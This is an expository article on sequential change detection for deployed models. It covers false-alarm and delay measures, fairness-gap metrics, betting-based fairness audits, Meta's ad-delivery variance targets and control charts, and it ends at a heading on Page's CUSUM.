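# Sequential change detection for fairness and behaviour metrics in deployed models

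## What a monitor decides and how its errors are measured

Sequential change detection is the branch of statistics concerned with deciding, after each new item of data arrives, whether the process producing the data has changed. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, trace the field to the industrial quality control of the 1920s and 1930s, when Walter Shewhart proposed raising an alarm the first time a measurement falls outside limits fixed in advance.

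People who run machine-learning models have much the same problem. After a credit model passes its tests and goes into use, the applicants, economic conditions and software change in ways that no test covered. The model may become less accurate, or it may stay accurate overall while its errors become concentrated in one group of applicants. Its scores keep the same format in either case, so someone has to monitor the model to detect the change.

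### The stream and the alarm

A monitor reads a stream, which is a sequence of predictions, outcomes or scores in order. For the credit model, an entry could be 1 when a prediction turned out wrong and 0 when it turned out right. A language model's output is longer and messier, but Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, also reduces each completed exchange to a single number, such as a safety score. Xie describes deployment as changing the question from "Is this answer good?" to "Has the system's behavior changed?"

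After each entry the monitor computes a statistic $W_t$ from everything it has read so far and compares it with a threshold $b$. The alarm time is the first crossing,

$$T = \min\{t : W_t > b\}.$$

Only entries up to time $t$ go into $W_t$, so the monitor cannot wait to see how things turn out before it commits itself.

A fault at Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, illustrates how hard detection can be. According to a status notice quoted in *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025), a bug degraded the answers to a small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4 requests from 5 August to 4 September 2025, and its impact grew from 29 August. For the first three weeks, nearly all answers still came from the unchanged process, so a monitor would have had to detect a small change amid much ordinary variation. On 12 September, more than five weeks after the first bug began, Anthropic announced in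 its incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had identified the root causes.

### Measuring false alarms

Let $X_1, X_2, \ldots$ be the stream of observations. They follow the baseline, which is the metric's behaviour when nothing has gone wrong, until a change point $\nu$, the first observation that follows some other distribution. The change point is not known in advance, and $\nu = \infty$ if nothing ever changes. An alarm at time $T$ is a false alarm if $T < \nu$. If $T \ge \nu$, the detection delay is $T - \nu$. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2023) instead takes $\nu$ to be the last unchanged observation, which shifts every delay by one. Below, $\mathbb{P}_\infty$ and $\mathbb{E}_\infty$ denote probability and expected value when no change ever happens, and $\mathbb{E}_\nu$ denotes expected value when the change comes at $\nu$.

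The usual measure of false alarms is the average run length, or ARL, the expected number of observations until an alarm when there is nothing to find:

$$\text{ARL} = \mathbb{E}_\infty[T].$$

The reciprocal of the ARL is the false-alarm rate. In *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) interpret this rate as how often false alarms occur if the operator restarts the monitor after each one. The ARL is measured in observations, so an ARL of 1,000 means a false alarm about every two years and nine months on a stream with one entry a day, and about every 17 minutes on a stream with one entry a second.

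An ARL is also only a mean, so it can hide a high chance of an early false alarm. A monitor that has a 50% chance of a false alarm on its first observation, and otherwise waits until observation 1,999, has an ARL of exactly 1,000. *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2011) describes a more local measure that would reveal this problem, the chance of a false alarm within the next $m$ observations, given none so far. This chance must stay below a chosen level wherever the window of $m$ observations starts.

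Some operators care less about the average wait than about whether a false alarm happens at all. For them the measure is the probability of false alarm, or PFA. Song (2026), in *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data*, separates a limit on the PFA up to a stated horizon $H$ from a limit that holds for ever:

$$\mathbb{P}_\infty(T \le H) \le \alpha_H, \qquad \mathbb{P}_\infty(T < \infty) \le \alpha.$$

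A long average run length (ARL) does not guarantee a low probability of false alarm (PFA), either over a fixed period or over an unlimited run. Song gives the example of a series of independent tests, each with probability $1/\gamma$ of a false signal. The ARL is $\gamma$, as required, yet the monitor is certain to raise a false alarm eventually. With $\gamma = 1{,}000$, the PFA is about 10% over the first 100 observations and 63% over the first 1,000. A limit on the PFA over an unlimited run does satisfy any ARL requirement, because a monitor that has some chance of never raising a false alarm has an infinite expected time to one. Such a limit is a much stronger guarantee, but it makes the monitor slower to detect real changes.

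The older literature also uses "probability of false alarm" to mean $\mathbb{P}(T < \nu)$, where the analyst treats the change point as random and assigns it a probability distribution. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) points out that this probability is not well defined when the change point is fixed but unknown. Much of the theory therefore uses the mean time to a false alarm.

### Measuring delay

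Delay is harder to reduce to one number, because it depends on when the change comes and on the state of the monitor at that moment. One might hope for a procedure with the shortest expected delay at every possible change point. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), on the work of the statistician Gary Lorden, notes that under an ARL requirement no such procedure exists. Lorden's answer in 1971 was to judge a procedure by its worst case:

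$$\text{WADD}(T) = \sup_{\nu \ge 1}\ \operatorname{ess\,sup}\ \mathbb{E}_\nu\big[(T-\nu)^+ \mid X_1, \ldots, X_{\nu-1}\big].$$

In words: take the least favourable history before the change (the "ess sup", a maximum that ignores histories of probability zero), then the least favourable change point, and report the expected delay. The superscript plus counts a negative delay as zero. An unfavourable history is typically one in which chance has pushed the statistic as far below the threshold as it can go just when the change arrives. Moshe Pollak's later criterion drops that piece of pessimism. It averages over all histories in which the monitor has not yet raised an alarm, and keeps only the maximum over change points:

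$$\text{CADD}(T) = \sup_{\nu \ge 1}\ \mathbb{E}_\nu\big[T - \nu \mid T \ge \nu\big].$$

Lorden's worst-case delay is never smaller than Pollak's. When Halme and Koivunen simulated four classical detectors, all four were slowest to detect a change at the first observation, because the statistic starts far from the threshold. A quoted worst-case delay therefore often describes a monitor that has just been switched on. That figure is relevant to a model in its first days of use, but it may overstate the delay for one that has run for a year without an alarm.

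Lowering a monitor's threshold shortens the delay in detecting a change but makes false alarms more likely. Xie and colleagues illustrate this with random observations that have standard deviation 1 and a mean that rises from 0 to 0.1 at observation 500, a shift too small to see in a plot of the data. They monitored these observations with CUSUM, a running total of evidence for a change that resets to zero whenever it falls below zero. The total stays near zero for the first 500 observations and then starts to climb. It crosses a threshold of 2 only after the change, with a delay of 60 observations. It would cross a threshold of 1 sooner after the change, but it already reaches 1 at observation 112, which is a false alarm almost 400 observations before the change.

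That is one random run, and another would give different numbers. On average, making false alarms rarer lengthens the detection delay moderately. In Halme and Koivunen's simulations, the worst-case delay rose linearly with the logarithm of the ARL, so raising the ARL from 1,000 to 10,000 added no more observations to the delay than raising it from 100 to 1,000.

### Why a daily significance test fails

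A natural first attempt at a monitor skips all this. Each morning an engineer compares yesterday's data with the baseline, using an ordinary significance test at the 5% level. The 5% is the chance of a false positive from one test, on a sample whose size the analyst fixed beforehand. Thirty independent tests on thirty unchanged days give at least one false alarm with probability

$$1 - 0.95^{30} \approx 0.79.$$

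Over a year, the probability is practically 1. The engineer's monitor has an ARL of 20 days. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, calls this a trap because any fixed-sample test applied repeatedly to an unending stream eventually gives a false alarm, however stable the model is.

Real checks often share data, as when each day's test covers the past month. When they do, the formula for independent tests overstates the chance of a false alarm. Song simulated a related search, looking back over 120 unchanged observations for a change at any of 73 possible places. Thresholds that gave false positives 4% to 6% of the time at a single place gave them 30% to 51% of the time over the whole search, compared with 98% if the tests had been independent.

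Purpose-built drift detectors are not automatically better. Farran ran the seven detectors in a popular open-source library on 10,000 simulated streams, each with 2,500 unchanged observations before the change. Four of the seven raised a false alarm in more than 90% of the streams, while the best, ADWIN, did so in 0.9%. The test was partly unfair to the detectors that did badly, because Farran used the library's default settings and had to convert a continuous error to a binary one, split at its median, for four detectors built to read right-or-wrong signals. But many teams presumably run the default settings. ADWIN's 0.9% applies to streams of this length, because its guarantee covers a single window and the number of windows grows as the stream continues.

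Fixed cut-offs that involve no significance level can also produce frequent false alarms. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring without drift, using the population stability index (PSI), which sorts a feature into bins and compares the share of data in each bin with the baseline. At the standard industry threshold of 0.2, the monitor raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 observations a day, on an average of 12.2 days with 150, and on 1.6 days with 200. With ten bins, random scatter alone gives an average index of roughly 9 divided by the number of observations. At 50 observations a day this is 0.18, close to the threshold, so a cut-off that works for a team with more traffic can be useless for a team with less.

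Dividing the 5% by the number of planned tests (the Bonferroni correction) restores the guarantee, but open-ended monitoring has no planned number of tests. Some newer methods avoid this problem by using e-processes, which are running measures of evidence that remain valid no matter when monitoring stops.

### What can change, and when it does harm

So far a "change" has meant any departure from the baseline. For a model in use, it matters a good deal where the departure comes from. Let $X$ now be the input to the model, $Y$ the true outcome and $f$ the model, which predicts $f(X)$. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) sorts changes by splitting the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes:

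$$P(X, Y) = P(Y \mid X)\,P(X).$$

Covariate shift is a change in $P(X)$ alone, as when different people apply but people with the same application behave as before. Concept drift is a change in $P(Y \mid X)$, so that the same application now carries a different risk. The formula does not represent changes in $f$ or the software around it, which is a serious omission for language models. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) traced complaints about its coding tool to three changes the company had made: a new default for how much the model reasons, a caching optimisation that dropped earlier reasoning, and an instruction meant to make answers shorter. These changes could make answers worse even if users' requests stayed the same.

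Covariate shift is the easiest to see and is often harmless, but it does harm when it moves traffic towards inputs that the model handles badly. Suppose a model errs on 5% of ordinary cases and 20% of unusual ones. If unusual cases grow from 10% to 40% of the traffic, the overall error rate rises from 6.5% to 11%, although the error rate on each kind of case is unchanged. If the share of unusual cases shrinks instead, the overall error rate falls, but a monitor that only compares inputs with the baseline will still raise an alarm.

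Concept drift is usually harmful because the relation the model learned no longer holds, but a monitor cannot detect it from the inputs alone. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) lists it as the kind of drift that requires outcome labels to detect. Song proves more generally that if the data a test uses have the same distribution before and after a change, the test's probability of detecting the change is no higher than its false-alarm level, so a better test on the same data would not help.

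*From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of an input alarm that does not identify the cause of a change or the right response. Page visits by younger users suddenly drop in the data fed to a model that predicts which customers will leave. A marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers may have temporarily skewed the traffic, in which case the right response is to wait. A competitor's sale may have changed how younger users behave, in which case the model needs retraining. Or someone may have changed a data format without telling anyone. The alarm looks the same in each case. Engineers who receive many such alarms stop reading them, a problem known as alert fatigue.

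One remedy is to include harm in the definition of a change. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) counts a shift as harmful only when it raises the model's risk, meaning its average loss, too far above the level under normal conditions. There is some evidence that larger shifts are not always more harmful. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) built a detector for models of tabular data and found that its signal grew with how much a shift hurt performance, not with the size of the shift.

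### The common fairness metrics

Average loss can stay flat while one group's treatment gets worse, so monitors also track gaps between groups. For example, a hospital model might give each patient a score $S$ between 0 and 1 and flag some patients for extra care ($D = 1$). The hospital later learns which patients needed the care ($Y = 1$). Each patient belongs to a group $G$, which is either $a$ or $b$.

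| Metric | Definition | Needs true outcomes? |
|---|---|---|
| Selection-rate gap | $P(D{=}1 \mid G{=}a) - P(D{=}1 \mid G{=}b)$ | No |
| True positive rate gap | $P(D{=}1 \mid Y{=}1, G{=}a) - P(D{=}1 \mid Y{=}1, G{=}b)$ | Yes |
| False positive rate gap | $P(D{=}1 \mid Y{=}0, G{=}a) - P(D{=}1 \mid Y{=}0, G{=}b)$ | Yes |
| Calibration by group | how far $P(Y{=}1 \mid S{=}s, G{=}g)$ lies from $s$, for each group $g$ | Yes |

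The model's true positive rate is the share it flags among patients who need care, and its false positive rate is the share it flags among patients who do not. Calibration means that, in either group, a patient who scores 0.7 has a 70% chance of needing care.

The same event can affect these metrics differently. Suppose the model flags 80% of patients who need care and 10% of those who do not, in both groups, and that 50% of group $a$ and 30% of group $b$ need care. It then flags 45% of $a$ and 31% of $b$, so the selection-rate gap is 14 points, while true and false positive rates are equal across groups. Now suppose the need in group $b$ falls to 20%, but the features of patients who need care, and of those who do not, are distributed as before. This is label shift, a change in $P(Y)$ with $P(X \mid Y)$ fixed. The selection-rate gap widens to 21 points, and the gaps in true and false positive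 rates stay at zero. Calibration in group $b$ worsens, because the share of flagged patients who need care drops from 77% to 67%. The hospital has to choose which metric to protect, and that choice determines whether this event should raise an alarm.

Leest and colleagues warn that overall metrics can miss local failures, such as concept drift within a single group. If group $b$ supplies a tenth of the patients who need care and its true positive rate falls from 80% to 60% while the rate for other patients stays at 80%, the rate for the whole hospital falls only to 78%, although the gap between the groups grows from zero to 20 points.

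## Choosing the metric and the size of change that matters

Suppose the hospital wants its model to flag the same proportion of patients who need extra care in each group. This means the groups should have equal true positive rates. To turn this requirement into a stream of numbers, the hospital excludes every patient who turned out not to need extra care. For each remaining patient, it records a 1 if the model flagged them and a 0 if it did not, keeping a separate list for each group. The mean of each list is that group's true positive rate.

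Other metrics take the same form. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) defines a model as fair when its mean output is the same in every group, among cases that meet a condition the analyst chooses. With no added condition, this definition compares selection rates between groups. If the analyst conditions on the true outcome, it compares true positive rates or false positive rates.

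The condition also affects how quickly data accumulate. Suppose the hospital sees 1,000 patients a month, a tenth of them from group $b$, and 30% of group $b$ need care. The stream for group $b$'s selection rate then gains 100 entries a month, while the stream for its true positive rate gains 30, and the hospital can add each of those 30 only once it knows the outcome.

### Three ways to chart a gap

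The simplest design is one chart per group, each with its own baseline. If the true positive rate falls from 80% to 60% in both groups, both charts will eventually raise an alarm. A chart that tracks only the gap between the two rates will not, because the gap stays at zero, even though 20 more of every 100 patients who need care now go without it.

A gap chart does better than separate group charts when the groups move in opposite directions. The number of observations a monitor needs is roughly proportional to the variance of an entry divided by the square of the shift. With a true positive rate of 80%, an entry has variance $0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.16$, and the difference between two patients, one from each group, has variance 0.32. If the rate rises to 90% in group $a$ and falls to 70% in group $b$, the ratio is 16 on each group's own chart and 8 on the gap chart, so the gap chart needs about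 half as many observations. If only group $b$ changes, falling to 60%, the ratio is 4 on its own chart and 8 on the gap chart, so its own chart needs about half as many. Separate charts also miss any gap that already existed in the model's first month if each group's baseline comes from that month.

Many dashboards use a third design, which recomputes the gap on successive windows, such as calendar months. The result is easy to read but noisy. With 200 patients who need care in each group, the standard error of the gap is 4 percentage points, so a real gap of 5 points is hard to tell from zero in a single month. A change that begins halfway through a window appears at half its size. If the engineer compares each month only with the one before, a gap that grows by one point a month may never stand out, even though it reaches 12 points in a year.

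Longer windows reduce noise but respond more slowly. The longest window covers everything since launch, and Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, show that the $t$-th outcome can move its average by at most $1/t$. If a selection rate jumps by 20 points after 10,000 decisions, the running average will have moved by less than 2 points after 1,000 more. Because of this lag, Cano et al. treat average fairness and current fairness as separate quantities, which may need different monitors.

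A reasonable default is to run the group charts and the gap chart together, though each then needs a stricter threshold to keep the overall number of false alarms down.

### Has the gap changed, or is it over the limit?

Let $\Delta_t$ be the gap at time $t$, $\Delta_0$ its baseline value and $\varepsilon$ the tolerance. A monitor can test either of two hypotheses:

$$\text{no change: } \Delta_t = \Delta_0 \text{ for all } t, \qquad \text{within the limit: } |\Delta_t| \le \varepsilon \text{ for all } t.$$

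People often confuse a change in the fairness gap with a breach of the limit because they assume that the baseline was fair. Suppose the limit is 5 points. A model that starts with a gap of 12 points and stays there has been over the limit since its first day, even though it has not changed. A model whose gap grows from 1 point to 3 has changed but is still within the limit. A test for change helps an engineer looking for a broken data feed, while a legal or ethical obligation usually concerns the limit.

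In *Deciding When to Decide*, Zheng, Wiberg and Zhu (2026) measured how much it matters what a test looks for. Their method, RADAR, tests whether an earlier decision now falls short of the best available one by more than a tolerance. In one experiment, the decision was how to divide shelf space between clothing, footwear and accessories, and a photograph represented each item of demand. A harmless shift replaced some kinds of clothing with others but left the three categories' shares unchanged. A standard test for any change in the images raised an alarm in 90% of 50 trials when this shift was mild and in all of them when it was larger, while RADAR raised one in 4% to 6%. RADAR's advantage in this experiment came more from avoiding needless alarms than from finding harm. When a harmful shift changed the best division of the shelves, the two methods performed about equally well at the largest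 size tested, with detection rates of 68% for RADAR and 66% for the standard test.

Zheng and colleagues also applied RADAR to the Atlanta police department's division of 78 patrol beats into six zones, which was meant to balance workload between them and was in force from December 2011 to March 2019. A conventional change detector was above its threshold at every monitoring time, so it did not help decide when to redraw the zones. With a relative tolerance of 20%, RADAR first crossed its threshold in June 2016. The plan adopted in 2019 reduced workload imbalance by 43%, which supports the alarm, but evidence from one city is not enough to establish that June 2016 was the right time.

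### Testing for unfairness by betting

Chugg and colleagues test for a gap between groups without a baseline period. In the simplest version of their method, the null hypothesis is that the two groups have equal means, $\mu_0 = \mu_1$. At each step the auditor receives one model output between 0 and 1 from each group, $\hat{Y}_t^0$ and $\hat{Y}_t^1$. If outputs arrive faster from one group, the auditor waits for a new output from the slower group and pairs it with the average of those that have built up from the faster one.

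An imaginary bettor starts with wealth $K_0 = 1$ and stakes money on the model being unfair. Before seeing pair $t$ she picks a number $\lambda_t$, and after seeing it her wealth becomes

$$K_t = K_{t-1}\,\big(1 + \lambda_t(\hat{Y}_t^0 - \hat{Y}_t^1)\big).$$

For example, with $\lambda_t = 0.25$, her wealth grows by a quarter when the model flags only the patient from group 0, shrinks by a quarter when it flags only the patient from group 1, and otherwise stays the same. If the groups have equal means, her gains and losses cancel on average, however she picks $\lambda_t$ from earlier pairs. If the means differ, she can learn which way to bet. Chugg and colleagues choose $\lambda_t$ by the online Newton step, a standard rule for adjusting a number as data arrive. Their $\lambda_t$ starts at zero and stays between $-1/2$ and $1/2$.

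The auditor stops and declares the model unfair when the wealth $K_t$ is at least $1/\alpha$. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the wealth ever reaches that level under a fair model is at most $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the threshold is 20, and the chance of wrongly declaring a fair model unfair is at most 5% over the whole run, however often anyone looks at the results. If the budget runs out first, the auditor may draw a random number $U$ between 0 and 1, once only, and declare the model unfair if the wealth is at least $U/\alpha$.

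When the gap is $\Delta$, the expected number of pairs before rejection is at most of order

$$\frac{1}{\Delta^2}\log\frac{1}{\Delta^2\alpha}.$$

If the true positive rates were 80% and 70%, a bettor who already knew the best stake, about 0.26, would need about 230 pairs on average to turn 1 into 20. If the rates were 80% and 75%, she would need about 850. The real procedure takes longer because it has to learn its stake.

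The data need not be a random sample of the population. An organisation may have collected them for another purpose, and its sampling may change in response to earlier results, as long as it sets the probabilities for each draw before making it. The auditor weights each output by how common such a person is in the population relative to the sample, and shrinks the bets so that no weighted loss can make the wealth negative. If some kind of person is five times as common in the population as in the sample, the shrinking factor is 0.1, and the bound on the number of pairs is the same as for a gap a tenth as large. The auditor also has to know the population's make-up, or at least limit the error in an estimate of it.

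The same scheme can include a tolerance $\varepsilon$. The bettor splits her money between two games, one with payoff $1 + \lambda_t(\hat{Y}_t^0 - \hat{Y}_t^1 - \varepsilon)$ and one with the groups swapped. Each game's wealth is scaled to start at 1, and the auditor rejects when either reaches $2/\alpha$. The bound on the number of pairs now depends on $\Delta - \varepsilon$, so a gap of 10 points with a tolerance of 5 is about as hard to detect as a gap of 5 points with no tolerance.

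Anyone who implements this version should restrict $\lambda_t$ to zero or above, which the published rule does not do. Otherwise, negative stakes can increase the wealth even when the model is perfectly fair. For example, if the true gap is zero and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a stake of $-0.25$ multiplies the wealth by 1.025 on average.

Chugg and colleagues tried the basic test on credit-default records, US census data and synthetic health-insurance data, where their models had gaps of 0.034, 0.09 and about 0.06. They compared it with two ways of repeating an ordinary permutation test, which shuffles the group labels to see what gaps chance would produce. One runs the permutation test on each new batch at the full level $\alpha$. The other runs it on batch $j$ at level $\alpha/2^j$, which keeps the total chance of a false alarm below $\alpha$ but makes later tests very strict. With $\alpha = 0.05$,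 the tenth batch is tested at a level of about 0.00005. They ran each test 300 times, at values of $\alpha$ from 0.01 to 0.1.

The uncorrected tests occasionally rejected sooner than betting, but only with a false positive rate of about one half. The corrected tests were slower than betting. When the model was fair for 400 steps and then became unfair, even the corrected tests sometimes had false positive rates above 10%, while betting's rate stayed within its significance level. On the insurance data, betting also beat the corrected tests when up to 70% of the people in its sample came from one region and the corrected tests had a representative sample. Chugg and colleagues acknowledge that they compared betting only with repeated fixed-sample tests, so these results do not show how it compares with other sequential methods.

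The test can be slow to detect a change because it accumulates evidence from the first pair, so a long fair period dilutes later evidence of unfairness. In the proof for a model that becomes unfair after $n$ pairs, the guaranteed time to an alarm is about $2n$ pairs when $n$ is large, so the delay after the change could be as long as the fair period. The test therefore suits an audit of limited length better than a monitor that runs for years.

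### An interval after every decision

If a test has not rejected the hypothesis that a model is fair, the model may be fair or there may be too little data to detect unfairness. The monitors in *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2023) avoid this ambiguity by reporting an estimate with error bounds after every decision and letting the reader judge whether the model is fair.

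The main example is a bank that lends at equal rates to eligible people in two groups. Repayments raise credit scores and defaults lower them, so the bank's own decisions can widen the difference in average score between the groups. The monitor reads one long sequence of applicants, decisions and repayments, and updates its estimate of that difference after each event. It works without information about the bank's policy, but it requires a "change function" that gives the effect of each event on the group's average. For example, if a repayment adds one point to a borrower's score in a group of $N$ people, the average rises by $1/N$. The monitor adds up these effects, so errors in the change function accumulate. Having an accurate change function is a strong assumption for a bank that does not know exactly how a credit bureau computes its scores.

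How far an operator can trust the intervals depends on whether the 95% applies to each one separately or to all of them together. Cano and colleagues call a monitor pointwise sound if each interval contains the true value with the stated probability. If it runs indefinitely, such a monitor will almost certainly be wrong at some point, like the daily significance test. With a uniformly sound monitor, the stated probability is that every interval contains the true value. If an operator uses this kind of monitor and raises an alarm only when the whole interval lies beyond the tolerance, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%.

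The interval can also show that the data are inconclusive, which a plain alarm cannot. With a tolerance of 5 points, an interval from 1 to 4 is evidence of compliance, one from 6 to 11 is evidence of a breach, and one from 2 to 9 means that the operator needs more data. No monitor can provide such evidence about the distant future without assumptions. Cano and colleagues point out that a process that will always produce zeros cannot be distinguished from one that has produced only zeros so far but is about to switch to ones, however long it has been observed.

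### Comparing scores before outcomes arrive

Calculating the true positive rate requires outcomes, which may take months to arrive. *FairCanary* (Ghosh, Shanbhag and Wilson, 2022) describes a monitoring system of the same name that uses only the model's scores. The system sorts each group's scores, divides them into equal-sized bins and subtracts one group's mean score from the other's in each bin. With ten bins, it compares the lowest-scoring tenth of women with the lowest-scoring tenth of men, and so on up to the highest-scoring tenth. With one bin, it compares the two groups' overall means.

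Ghosh and colleagues tested the one-bin version on a simulated model that predicts salaries for 20,000 job seekers a day. On the second day a data fault recorded every woman with a postgraduate degree as having only a first degree, which cut her predicted salary by \$20,000. The difference between the groups went from \$156 to −\$8,677, and it returned to normal on the third day when the fault was gone. (The direction is clear but the size is odd. Postgraduates make up a fifth of the simulated applicants, so the fault should have lowered women's mean by about \$4,000.)

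They then checked whether two conventional metrics would have raised an alarm. Both require a cut-off that separates a good predicted salary from a bad one. The ratio of women's to men's rates of good predicted salaries was 0.99 with a cut-off of \$50,000, 0.85 with \$100,000 and 0.66 with \$200,000. Under a rule that the ratio must be at least 0.8, the fault is detected only at the highest cut-off. The difference in rates never exceeded 8.3 points, well within the 20 points that Ghosh and colleagues allowed.

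Comparing scores can catch this kind of fault quickly, but it does not distinguish an unfair difference from one that reflects a real difference between the groups. In the hospital, group $a$ needs care more often than group $b$, so its scores should be higher even when the true positive rates are equal. Ghosh and colleagues therefore recommend their metric as a supplement to metrics that use outcomes. The developer must still choose the number of bins and the size of difference that triggers an alert.

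### Where the tolerance comes from

The 0.8 in that check comes from the four-fifths rule in the employee selection guidelines that US federal agencies issued in 1978. The rule treats a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. A monitor can test this with the betting method by recording $0.8D_a - D_b$ for each pair of applicants, one from each group, where $D$ is 1 if the employer selects the applicant and 0 otherwise. The mean of this stream is above zero exactly when group $b$'s selection rate is less than four-fifths of group $a$'s.

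Another common rule of thumb allows a difference of up to 0.1 between two rates. It has less authority than the four-fifths rule. Ghosh and colleagues found no conventionally accepted value for the difference and chose 0.2 to match the four-fifths rule. The two rules can disagree. Selection rates of 10% and 5% pass the 0.1 rule but fail the four-fifths rule, since their ratio is 0.5. Rates of 90% and 75% fail the 0.1 rule but pass the four-fifths rule, with a ratio of 0.83. For rare outcomes the 0.1 rule is close to useless, because an employer who hires 9% of one group and nobody from the other would pass.

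Neither number reflects how much harm an error does, so a better starting point is to count the people affected. If 500 patients in group $b$ need care each year, a gap of 5 points in the true positive rate means 25 more missed patients than at group $a$'s rate. The same gap in the false positive rate, among 2,000 patients who do not need care, means 100 more unnecessary referrals. If a missed patient may die and an unnecessary referral takes an hour of a nurse's time, the hospital should set a much tighter tolerance on the first gap. The tolerance should also depend on how disruptive it is to act on an alarm. Zheng and colleagues allowed 20% in Atlanta, where a new map would have moved staff and command structures, and 10% in the shelf-space experiment.

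### The targets Meta accepted for housing ads

Tolerances can also be negotiated. The Justice Department's summary of *United States v. Meta Platforms* describes a June 2022 complaint that Meta's algorithms discriminated in choosing which Facebook users saw housing ads. In the settlement, Meta agreed to build a Variance Reduction System. *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023) explains that the system starts measuring an ad's audience once enough people have seen the ad, and keeps correcting the audience throughout the campaign.

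For each demographic group, Meta compares the group's share of an ad's impressions with its share of all the ad impressions that the ad's eligible audience received in the past 30 days. Meta defines "variance" as half the sum of the absolute differences between these shares across all groups. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which men and women each make up half of the eligible impressions. If the ad's impressions split 40 to 60, the variance is 10%.

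The agreement sets a limit for each ad and a minimum share of ads that must meet it. The Justice Department had Meta reach the targets in stages. Guidehouse, the consulting firm that acts as outside reviewer, reports the results for May to August 2024 in *Meta VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024). This is the latest period covered by the reports listed in the case summary.

| Attribute and limit on variance | Target, ads with at least 300 impressions | Result | Target, ads with over 1,000 impressions | Result |
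|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race or ethnicity, 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race or ethnicity, 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target, and it exceeded the race target by more than it had in the last four months of 2023, when Guidehouse reported 81.3% against the same target of 80.1%.

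The targets may be looser for small ads partly because chance affects their variance more. If an ad reached men and women at random from an evenly split audience, its variance would exceed 5% about 8% of the time with 300 impressions and about 0.2% of the time with 1,000. But the targets also leave room for serious failures, because up to 8.3% of the larger ads may exceed the 10% limit on sex by any amount.

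Guidehouse's figures matched Meta's exactly, but Guidehouse calculated them from totals that Meta supplied, so the match is weaker confirmation than it sounds. Meta also has to estimate race from surnames and postal areas. In tests on synthetic data, Guidehouse found that the results were sensitive to how confident Meta must be before it assigns a person to a group.

Imana and colleagues object to the metric. It counts impressions, so Meta could correct an imbalance by showing an ad repeatedly to the same few people. An ad with 1,000 impressions counts as much as one with a million, so Meta could meet the targets by correcting only small advertisers' campaigns. Like any gap metric, it also improves when the better-served group loses access. Imana and colleagues ran pairs of identical campaigns, with and without the system, and found that it reduced variance but reached fewer people for the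 same money. When they instead split an advertiser's budget between groups, every group saw more of the ads than under Meta's system, at a lower cost to the advertiser.

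## Control charts and the fastest possible detection

Once a hospital has chosen a metric and the size of change that matters, it needs a rule for deciding when the incoming data should trigger an alarm. Statisticians and factory engineers developed four such rules between the 1920s and the 1960s.

To compare them, take a large hospital where 100 patients a day turn out to need extra care. The model normally flags 80% of them. The hospital wants an alarm if this true positive rate falls to 70%, and it accepts one false alarm every two years on average, an ARL of 73,000 cases. Suppose for now that it learns each patient's true need the same day.

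### Shewhart charts

A Shewhart chart raises an alarm when the latest measurement $X_t$ is too far from its baseline mean $\mu_0$:

$$|X_t - \mu_0| > 3\sigma,$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of $X_t$ while nothing has changed. Three is the usual multiple, according to SAS's *XCHART Statement*, a page from a statistical software manual.

The hospital can use each day's true positive rate as $X_t$. With 100 cases a day, $\sigma = \sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2/100}$, or 4 percentage points, so the lower limit is 68%. If nothing changes, the daily rate drops below this limit about once in 645 days, a little more often than the hospital wanted. If the true rate falls to 70%, each day has a 29% chance of an alarm and the average wait is 3.5 days. If it falls only to 75%, the chance is 4.5% a day and the average wait is 22 days.

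JMP's *CUSUM and EWMA Control Charts*, another software maker's guide, describes Shewhart charts as very good at detecting large changes quickly. In the hospital, a collapse to 50% would almost certainly cause an alarm on the first day. The chart is slow to detect small changes because it uses only the current measurement. Seven days in a row at 73% would be overwhelming evidence of a fall, since the standard error over 700 cases is only 1.5 points. The chart would still raise no alarm, because none of those days is below the 68% limit.

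### Exponentially weighted moving averages

One way to use earlier data is to average them, giving recent measurements more weight. The exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA, does this with the recursion

$$Z_t = (1-\lambda)Z_{t-1} + \lambda X_t, \qquad Z_0 = \mu_0.$$

Lucas and Saccucci (1990), in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Schemes*, credit this chart to Roberts (1959). The weight $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1, and setting it to 1 gives a Shewhart chart. In the long run, the standard deviation of $Z_t$ is $\sigma\sqrt{\lambda/(2-\lambda)}$, so a smaller $\lambda$ reduces noise and allows tighter limits.

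With $\lambda = 0.2$, the standard deviation in the hospital example drops from 4 points to 1.33 for the EWMA, and the three-sigma limit rises from 68% to 76%. After a fall to 75%, the expected value of the EWMA moves by one point on the first day and passes the limit on the eighth, much sooner than the Shewhart chart's 22 days. After a fall to 70%, it passes the limit on the third day, so the two charts are about equally fast.

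The operator has to choose $\lambda$ to suit a particular size of change. A small $\lambda$ suits small, lasting changes, but it delays the response to a large one because each new measurement gets little weight. Detection also takes longer if measurements happen to be high just before the change, because the EWMA then starts above the baseline and has further to fall.

### Page's CUSUM

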